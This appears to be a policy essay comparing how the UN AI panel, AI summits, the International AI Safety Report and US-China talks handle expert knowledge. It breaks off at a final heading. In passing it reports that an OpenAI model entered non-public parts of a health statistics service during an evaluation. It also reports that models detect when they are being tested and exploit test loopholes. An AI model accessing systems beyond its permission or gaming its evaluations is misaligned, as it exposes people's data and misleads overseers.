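Governments promised to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, and negotiated the details in 2025. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the first revision of the draft resolution, dated 15 May. Under that revision, a 20-member committee would have appointed the Panel. States would have elected half of the committee through a new "Plenary on AI", and the UN Secretary-General would have named the other half. The Plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work.

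The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dropped the committee and the plenary. Instead, the Secretary-General would propose 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. Later versions kept that arrangement but changed much of the rest.

| Version | Conflicts of interest | Limits on membership | What governments would agree on later |
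|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision | Disclosure encouraged | No cap | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Third revision | Disclosure required | Two per nationality, no UN staff | A resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision | Disclosure required | Two per affiliation, no UN staff | A declaration that outsiders could endorse |
| Final text | Disclosure required | Two per nationality or affiliation, no UN staff | "Common understandings" |

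The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*), by consensus on 26 August 2025. Panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

The second revision encouraged candidates to report "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The United Nations' third revision made disclosure compulsory but dropped those words. The final rule covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", which leaves some doubt about whether candidates must report an interest that only appears to be a conflict.

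Governments also changed their minds about their own influence on the choice of members. Under the third revision, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to nominations from governments and others. The fourth revision dropped this instruction, and the final text restored it only for nominations from governments.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains some of the disagreement over the Panel. Developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies.

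The result is mostly what the richer countries wanted, although governments can question the Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. Oweke also reports that governments could not agree on detailed working rules and settled for a vague resolution. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments adopts the rules on conflicts of interest and on how experts prepare reports. Resolution 79/325 requires Panel members to disclose their interests but does not specify who checks the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or what happens if there is a conflict. Under the biodiversity convention, an NGO could ask for an expert's disclosure form, and so found that an affiliation was missing.

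### Choosing the 40 members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members on the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

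The United States had asked for the vote. Its representative called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen it. The first objection seems overstated, because the Panel can't make rules or even recommend policies. The second is stronger, because the resolution required an open call with published criteria, but the General Assembly received a list with exactly as many names as seats.

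Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine was concerned about a potential conflict of interest. In the UN cyber talks, one such objection would have excluded an organisation. Here, neither Ukraine's objection nor opposition from the country with the most advanced AI industry affected the appointment.

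The final list respects the limit on nationality. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Nationality is a poor guide to where members work, however. Oweke counts four whose main job is at a large American technology company. Both Americans on the Panel come from universities, so all four must be nationals of other countries. The limit on affiliation allows up to two people from any one company.

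Like the pesticide companies' scientists at IPBES, these members bring knowledge that outsiders lack, and four people out of 40 can't control the conclusions. But an employee may not be free to share what the company knows, and may find it awkward to sign a finding that hurts the company.

To reduce this problem, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested keeping people with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee, but allowing up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group. Companies and civil society would each have had an advisory council. This would have preserved most of the access to industry knowledge while leaving the final judgements to others. But so many AI researchers have worked for companies or taken their money that "direct ties" would have needed a careful definition.

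Panel members can also have non-commercial interests. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, co-founded the news site Rappler and has long campaigned against online disinformation. Both have knowledge that the Panel needs, and both have a professional stake in how seriously governments take certain risks, though their roles are public.

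### A report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting in March. An IPCC assessment, by comparison, takes six or seven years. The panel's members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa told journalists that they had written the text in about a month and a half and that its data ran through May.

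The Panel had full discretion over the content. Three staff from the UN University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the Panel on substance. Nine officials from UN agencies served as rapporteurs, although UN employees can't be Panel members. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke writes that governments had not wanted the office to run it.

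Bengio said that people familiar with the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary had advised the Panel to keep science and policy separate. He believes that mixing the truth with preferences distorts it. The Panel therefore avoided deletions like those that governments forced on the IPCC in Berlin. It could also name the countries where computing power is concentrated, even though countries have objected to less sensitive statements in IPCC summaries. The United States has 75% of the capacity of the largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%.

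It is less clear how the members settled their own disagreements. Ressa described the findings as "the minimum we all agree on". The report's disclaimer is weaker. It describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous") and says no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which findings some members doubted.

The secretariat thanked four donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and said the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Under Resolution 79/325, voluntary contributions should be public. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points out that the Panel's report gives no amounts, and argues that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence.

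In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after an investigation into the Panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. These links are less direct than a salary from either company, and they don't show that anyone changed a finding. But the Panel's report discusses both companies, so its readers have good reason to want to know how much each donor gave and for what.

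### Testing some of the claims

The report's best-known claims are about how quickly AI is improving. Its summary cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. That fairly described the evidence in July. A chart in the report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months afterwards.

However, the summary leaves out how often the agents succeed. METR, the research group that makes these measurements, bases its headline figure on the length of task that an agent completes half the time. A minister could easily assume the agents were reliable.

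The report also predicted that, if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. This prediction was sound, and agents were already completing some such tasks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published the same month, Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. But the report gave no success rate, and this omission mattered. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, only 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours.

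Another claim is that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". The only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, so the Panel applied one company's figure to the whole industry. The Panel's inference from it has held up better. The report noted that some forecasters expected AI-written code to speed up AI development. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research.

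The clearest mistake is the summary's claim that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". A later chapter gives the correct finding, which is that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes the year, replaces "roughly" with "over" and omits the country, so a government in Africa or Asia might be reassured by a statistic that doesn't apply to it.

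The report also contradicts itself on elections. One chapter refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". A box in a later chapter describes the cases much more cautiously. In one, someone cloned a head of state's voice to discourage people from voting. In another, the role of social media platforms in an annulled election was still disputed. These cases show that people have tried to influence elections with AI, but not that they changed many votes. According to the box, experts disagree.

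The evidence for one medical claim is thin. The report says that an AI health assistant in a "national digital health application" sorted patients with 93% accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". It cites a trade magazine article about a product from SberHealth, a Russian company that the text doesn't name. The result may be right, but readers would probably treat it differently if they knew whose product it was.

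Most of these are faults of summary and sourcing, and a few weeks of outside review would probably have caught them. The Panel could collect written comments from governments, as the IPCC does, without giving them any power of approval. Under the Oxford proposal, the Panel would have published its drafts before finalising them. The preliminary report may now serve that purpose, since the Panel describes it as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The Panel can also issue briefs on single topics between reports, so it can correct a mistake much faster than the IPCC could if someone points it out.

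### What counts as AI, and what is left out

The Panel's definition of AI will matter more if governments borrow it. In its report, the Panel writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and infer from inputs how to generate outputs. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares this with definitions from the OECD and the EU, and argues that the new wording makes the people who design AI even less visible. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined" objectives. Its 2023 version, which the Council of Europe copied into its treaty, referred only to "explicit or implicit" objectives, and the Panel's definition doesn't mention objectives.

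Salvaggio's complaint is mainly about responsibility, and a definition can be technically accurate without assigning any. The report states elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. But the Panel's definition would be the weaker choice for a treaty, because a company could argue that the word "learn" excludes a system whose behaviour no longer changes once it is in use. This is a minor criticism of the report, since the Panel was introducing the subject to general readers and qualified its description with "broadly speaking".

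The ban on military subjects creates a different problem. The Panel had to leave out autonomous weapons, and it also left out any misuse of chemistry or biology that it considered military. It did cover cyberattacks, with a long box on Mythos, an Anthropic model that found old but previously unknown flaws in widely used software. An army could use the same model to break into another country's power grid. Governments that rely on the Panel will therefore learn what such models can do, but not what armies, which are among their most likely users, might do with them.

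### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, all governments could attend, and companies, campaign groups, universities and technical organisations could register. They could also send written comments beforehand. Resolution 79/325 calls for involving "all relevant stakeholders" and gives governments no procedure for objecting to any of them. Egriselda López, one of the Dialogue's two co-chairs, also leads the UN cyber talks, whose rules do include such a procedure.

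CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that, according to the summary, the Dialogue had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations. Others have given higher totals.

Organisations could attend much more easily than they could speak. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allowed two hours on the first morning for ministers and other government representatives, followed by one hour for everyone else. If each of the 1,000 organisations had spoken in that hour, it would have had less than four seconds. Outsiders had more of a chance in the thematic discussions, which covered AI's effects on society, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, the co-chairs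 had invited outsiders as well as governments to volunteer to help chair these discussions. Global Partners Digital nevertheless rates the process only "partly open" and warns that taking part once doesn't guarantee a place the next time.

Some companies had another way to reach the UN that week. Common Dreams reported that the ITU was setting up a separate AI for Good Global Commission, due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July. Its co-chairs were Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Amazon's chief executive was among the members. An executive on a small commission can probably argue a case for much longer than an NGO can at the Dialogue.

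Under the resolution, the Dialogue cannot adopt decisions, and its outcome is a summary written by the two co-chairs. Governments did not negotiate the summary, and more than 160 delegations could hardly have agreed on a text in two days anyway. Global Partners Digital thinks the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight. It does, since a government can ignore a text it never accepted, but it also means that no government could delete a paragraph it disliked.

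The co-chairs used this freedom cautiously. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI has great promise but also risks; countries have unequal access to computing power, data and skills; everyone should respect human rights and protect children; and no government or company can govern AI alone. These points are as general as the commitments in the cyber talks, so they contain little that could be wrong.

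The Panel's work may have influenced the summary. The co-chairs wrote that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", and the Panel had made the same distinction in a chapter heading a few days earlier. But developing countries had been asking for help with capacity long before that, so the emphasis may have come from them. The four areas don't include the Panel's more alarming findings. The Panel had warned that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that companies mostly design the safety tests for their own models. Neither warning seems to have been a point of convergence, although both bear directly on what governments might regulate.

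### The consultations in 2027

The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and this time governments are supposed to agree on common understandings about the priorities for AI governance. Its co-chairs will hold "intergovernmental consultations" on these understandings, and the results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. The consultations could begin before the May meeting, but the resolution sets no date for them.

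The role of outsiders is largely unsettled. The co-chairs must take into account "contributions from other stakeholders" as well as the summaries of earlier Dialogues. This gives companies, researchers and campaign groups a basis for sending comments, but no right to attend, speak or see drafts. The word "intergovernmental" suggests that only governments will negotiate. The fourth revision would have let outsiders endorse the result, which might have given governments a reason to show them the draft first, but the final text doesn't include that provision.

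The co-chairs could still open the meetings or publish drafts, since the resolution doesn't forbid it. An organisation that wants to influence the text would be unwise to wait for the Dialogue in May, because governments may already have settled much of the wording by then.

The Panel's position is almost as uncertain. The paragraph on the consultations doesn't mention the Panel, so its findings are guaranteed to reach them only through the co-chairs' summaries. At the same review, governments may also decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference, which gives those unhappy with its conclusions a chance to change its rules. The Panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states. Governments that want to include a definition of advanced AI or a threshold for testing it could ask the Panel to check the wording first, but they don't have to.

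## AI summits, the International AI Safety Report and the US–China dialogue

Governments that organise AI talks outside the UN can choose who attends, as the UK did for the first AI summit in 2023 and each later host has done since. The first summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Independent researchers write the report, and companies comment on it before publication. The United States and China began a new round of AI talks in 2026, and the only participants they have named are senior officials.

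### Guest lists at the summits

The UK invited fewer than 30 governments, including China's, to the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It also invited the main AI companies, academics and some civil society groups. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading developers backed a plan for governments to help test new models. More than 100 campaigners, trade unions and others complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI would affect most.

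At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks, to set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025.

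Campaign groups had no comparable text, so they could influence the thresholds mainly by persuading a company or its government. Having developers write the plans helps technical accuracy, because they know what their tests can measure. But each company can define danger differently, so it is hard for a government to tell which of the 12 is the strictest. A company can also change a threshold within days, whether to correct an error or to loosen a limit it finds inconvenient.

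Later hosts invited many more people. France brought more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries signed the resulting statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

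India added a large public exhibition to the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Several developers there voluntarily committed to sharing anonymised data on how people use AI and to testing models in more languages. India's technology minister wrote in a foreword to the safety report that, for poorer countries, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power.

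The wider guest lists may have helped shift the agenda from the most advanced models to access and development, but the hosts also wanted that shift. France and India chose both the guests and the subject, so we can't tell from the summits whether the guest lists or the hosts' preferences mattered more.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. As host, it can invite a research group that has annoyed several governments, whereas in the UN cyber talks one objection would keep that group out. But organisations cannot appeal if they are left off the list, and being invited once does not entitle them to an invitation the next time.

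### Who writes the safety report

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared account of what scientists know about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, leads the resulting International AI Safety Report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists review early drafts of the parts in their field. The writers then combine the parts into one draft and send it to four groups of reviewers.

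| Reviewers of the full draft | Who they are |
|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Senior advisers | 24 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu |
| Industry | 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft |
| Civil society | 30 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation |

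None of these reviewers can insist on a change. The writers had "full discretion" over the content, and they incorporate comments "where appropriate". Governments' nominees give only technical feedback, and Bengio has final responsibility. This prevents deletions like those that governments forced on the IPCC. The UK government is still involved, because its AI Security Institute provides staff for the secretariat, together with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

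The United States is not on the published list of countries that nominated an expert. The report probably lost little knowledge as a result, since nine of the writers work at American universities and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. But American negotiators may find it easier to ignore findings that their government did not help review.

China's position is roughly the reverse. It nominated an expert, and two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but none of the 18 companies is Chinese. The report has a section on models that anyone can download and modify. Chinese developers release many of the most capable ones and might have caught mistakes in that section that other reviewers missed.

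### What companies can change, and how fast the report dates

No writer lists a leading AI developer as their employer. Companies can therefore point out errors and supply facts, while people who work elsewhere decide what to do with them. This seems better than the UN panel's arrangement, in which four employees of large technology companies help make the final judgements.

Readers can't easily see what the companies asked for. The IPCC publishes its drafts and the comments on them, but the safety report's account of its procedure doesn't mention doing this. If a developer asked the writers to soften a sentence about its own model, readers would have no obvious way to find out.

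The groups of reviewers also overlap more than the table suggests. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Five organisations on that list, among them the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ one of the writers. Both facts make the outside review a little less independent than the numbers suggest, though neither discredits the report.

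Keeping up with AI progress is a harder problem. The second edition took about a year from the start of planning in February 2025, which is very fast by the IPCC's standards. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If that task length kept tripling every year, the published figure would be too low by a factor of three when the next annual edition came out.

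To reduce this lag, the team published two short "Key Updates" between the first and second editions. The first, in October 2025, dealt mainly with new capabilities, and the second, in November, with safeguards and risk management. On the same assumption about growth, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 1.7, so more frequent updates would remove much of the error, but not all of it. A negotiator who needs a threshold to last for years would do better to avoid figures that change this quickly.

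### What Washington and Beijing have made public

The US–China dialogue grew out of trade diplomacy. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, delegations discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng then led talks in New York on 20 September. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part, according to China Daily (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had also held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but outside this mechanism.

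Later that week, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but their descriptions differed. The table draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

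| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| General subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| Testing models before release | Expected on the agenda | Not listed |
| Human authority over important decisions | Expected on the agenda | Not listed |

The White House says both sides agreed to use the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Specialists usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability, and by that definition the channel would cover no model the public can use today. Officials presumably know what they mean, but two governments that use different names for the subject could easily disagree about whether a particular event falls within it.

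EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after a warning. It also reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's records were affected. Nothing public indicates whether the United States would have to tell China about an event like this. The US government could do so only if it knew about the event, and it would probably depend on OpenAI to tell it.

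In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on the 19th, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session on AI that month, or who attended if they did.

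The Chinese report on the New York talks names only the three politicians, not any scientists or company representatives. Technical advisers may well have attended, and both governments can consult their own developers at home. But no public list of either delegation seems to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone in the room had tested an advanced model.

### Are small closed talks better?

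A small meeting has advantages for this subject. The two countries have about 90% of the capacity of the largest known AI computing clusters, according to the UN panel, so an agreement between them would cover most of the world's most powerful systems. Officials can also discuss weaknesses that they would not admit in front of 190 governments. Former American officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China presumably hopes to learn as much about the United States.

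The chemical weapons treaty is also an encouraging precedent, as it kept the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked out between themselves. But both governments had chemists who had worked on such weapons for decades, and both took their figures to a conference where other countries could examine them.

The AI dialogue has no such second stage so far. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the most specific result from Shenzhen, which Bessent announced in a television interview: an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have spent years debating what human involvement means, because it could be anything from approving each target to only switching the system on. If the agreement goes no further than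 Bessent's summary, the two armies could both comply with it and behave quite differently. The leaders may have agreed on something more precise in private, but other governments can't adopt or correct wording they haven't seen.

Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. An official could describe a test accurately without realising that the latest models can tell it is a test. Most of the people who run these tests work at developers, government institutes and a few specialist groups, and a discussion without them would probably stay very general.

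Small talks therefore seem well suited to an incident channel, which needs trust and quick decisions more than a polished text. But the two sides still need to agree on what to report. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by EconoTimes, compares the channel to Cold War crisis contacts and worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. In the same EconoTimes report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. That would be a sensible use of closed talks, provided that the governments include some engineers.

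Mistakes in a definition or threshold that other countries will have to follow can take years to correct. The closed Wassenaar meeting produced faulty wording on hacking tools that stood for four years. Two governments could change a private understanding faster, but they would first have to find out that it was wrong.

### Evidence that only developers have

The most useful evidence about advanced AI models often exists only inside the companies that build them. This problem is unusually severe for AI, and including more experts in the talks would not solve it. Chemical companies had secrets too, but any well-equipped laboratory could measure how toxic a substance was. Outside researchers can similarly test a released model, but nobody outside the company can observe an unreleased model, or measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research, without its consent.

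Anthropic did agree in one case. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there until late October 2026, held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data, all without payment. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

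Readers can't do much to narrow that range themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Withholding them protects Anthropic's business, but the safety concern is also reasonable, since publishing the evidence might speed up the trend METR was measuring.

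The terms were better than simple secrecy because METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. A second or third group of experts would be especially useful for evidence this ambiguous, but they can't check the redacted material without access to it.

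Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates research. METR read a private version of the company's August risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If governments wrote a similar threshold into a treaty, they would need to know whether a company had reached it. Delegates who had only the public version of the company's report would have to choose between the developer's judgement and that of a small group to which the developer had given the private version.

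## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments controlled the wording of nine of the eleven texts below, and in most cases people outside government knew more about the technology than the delegates did. The cases differ in how close those outsiders got to the drafting and in how easily anyone could fix a mistake. The US–China dialogue is left out because there is no detailed published text to assess.

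The last column shows how each text rates on the four tests of accuracy, in this order: facts, definitions, workability and ease of correction. A dash means the test hardly applies.

| Text | Who held the knowledge | Outsiders admitted | Who controlled the wording | Who could block it | How errors get corrected | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries | Climate scientists | The authors; observers, who can't propose wording | Governments, consulting the authors | Any government | Mainly the next assessment | Good, mixed, –, poor |
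| Paris temperature goal | Climate scientists | Observers, under the one-third rule | Ministers | Any government | Periodic reviews | Good, poor, mixed, mixed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical companies, military chemists | Companies, in side meetings and trials | Governments | Any government | Lists can change in under two years | Mixed, good, good, good |
| Gene drive decision, 2018 | Developers, other biologists | Forum members, nominated experts, observers | Governments | Any government | A new decision at a later conference | Good, mixed, poor, good |
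| Hacking-tool controls, 2013 | Security companies and researchers | None until 2016 | Governments | Any member | Yearly revision, which took four years | Poor, poor, poor, mixed |
| UN cybercrime convention | Security companies and researchers | Accredited groups and companies | Governments | Over a third of governments, in a vote | Protocol or amendment | Mixed, poor, mixed, untested |
| UN cyber reports | Technology companies, incident responders | Groups that no government vetoed | Governments | Any government | The next report | Good, –, –, good |
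| Council of Europe AI convention | AI companies, academics | Observers, but not in the drafting group | Governments | Governments sought consensus | Amendment | Good, good, mixed, untested |
| Autonomous weapons draft | Armed forces, arms makers | Red Cross, academics, campaigners | The chair, then governments | Any government | Revision between rounds | Good, good, poor, good |
| UN AI panel's report | AI companies and researchers | Forty experts, four of them from large technology companies | The experts | No government | Yearly reports and short briefs | Mixed, mixed, –, good |
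| International AI Safety Report | AI companies and researchers | Reviewers from governments, companies and civil society | Independent writers | No government | Yearly editions and updates | Good, –, –, good |

These ratings are rough, and a careful reader could move several up or down a step. The chemical weapons treaty rates highest among the binding texts and the 2013 hacking-tool controls rate lowest, although governments wrote both. The differences suggest four claims about what makes a text accurate, but each claim has at least one case that fits it badly.

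### Access to drafting matters more than attendance

The two texts on hacking are the best evidence for this. Security researchers could attend the cybercrime talks but changed almost nothing, while two specialists on the US delegation helped rewrite the Wassenaar controls.

Research on other organisations supports part of the claim. Tallberg and colleagues, who see NGO influence as an exchange of information for access, surveyed a random sample of 900 NGOs in 2011 and 2012, and 423 completed the questionnaire. The sample included business associations and research institutes, and the groups worked with the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) or one of three regional organisations. Each group rated its own influence from 1 to 10 and said how many opportunities it had to get involved.

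Access predicted influence more consistently than anything else. Going from no opportunities to many added about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at UNEP and 3.6 in the regional organisations. Frequently supplying expertise or information about people's views added about 2.3 points at the UN but made no clear difference in the regional organisations. Having more staff didn't consistently help anywhere.

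However, the survey doesn't distinguish between attending a negotiation and taking part in its drafting group. Its closest measure is which stages of policymaking a group works on. Groups active in decision-making rated their influence about 0.7 points higher at the UN but 1.5 points lower at UNEP, where the sample was very small. These ratings are also the groups' own, and an influential group can make a text worse.

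A second study suggests that governments give outsiders more chances to help apply a text than to help write it. Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, coded the formal access rules of 298 bodies in 50 organisations, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1950 to 2010. Access was fairly low until about 1990 and then grew quickly, mostly because existing bodies changed their rules. But bodies that take decisions stayed the least open, and those that monitor and enforce compliance were the most open. The study covers only formal rules, so it can't show what outsiders did with their access.

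The Council of Europe's AI convention fits the claim least well, because its closed drafting group still got a better definition of AI by borrowing the OECD's. Borrowing works only when specialists elsewhere have already written a good definition.

### Trials find errors that debate misses

The trial inspections for the chemical weapons treaty showed that the draft's idea of a "facility" didn't suit plants that switched between products. Someone might have noticed this problem in a meeting, but the trials made it hard to overlook.

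The claim rests almost entirely on that treaty, because no other text in the table had a comparable programme of trials.

The Wassenaar controls fit this claim least well. Three computer scientists found the fault in the definition of intrusion software just by reading it. Like the trial inspectors, they applied general words to particular things, but they could do it at a desk. A few people who know the products well may be enough to check a definition. Inspections are harder to judge on paper because they depend on how managers behave, what the records contain and how the equipment is laid out.

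### Vetoes on outsiders remove expertise but rarely leave a traceable error

This claim comes from the UN cyber talks, where the reports were very general and excluded groups could still send comments. Better advice might have produced a more useful text, but nobody can compare that text with the real one. The vetoes could have made the reports less accurate without leaving a traceable error, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that they did no harm. A text with detailed definitions, written under the same admission rule, would be a fairer test.

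The Council of Europe is again the worst fit, this time because its veto excluded nobody who presented a case. In their study of access rules, Tallberg and colleagues found that organisations with more democratic members tend to be more open, so the likely explanation is that no government wanted to use the veto.

Vetoes over the text itself are easier to trace because the faulty wording stays in place. At Wassenaar, it stayed until every member accepted a replacement.

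### Government approval causes more omissions than falsehoods

The IPCC's 2014 summary on mitigation fits this claim best, because governments cut it heavily but in his complaint Stavins identified no false sentence that they had added. Two of the clearest factual mistakes in the table's scientific reports, the IPCC chapter's date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers and the UN AI panel's statistic about new jobs, were in text that had not gone through line-by-line approval.

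This doesn't mean that approval catches false statements, because the panel worked in a hurry and the IPCC's chapters are far longer than its summaries, so mistakes were more likely in both cases anyway. The IPCC's written review and the authors' presence in the room probably prevent more errors than the delegates' votes do.

Wassenaar is again the case that fits worst. Governments agreed on every word of the 2013 controls, and the problem was mainly what the words covered rather than what they left out. No group of authors was present to say that a sentence contradicted the evidence. The claim therefore seems to apply when governments approve an account of the facts that other people wrote and those people can object, but it is a poor guide to texts that governments write themselves.

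### Do closed doors improve bargaining?

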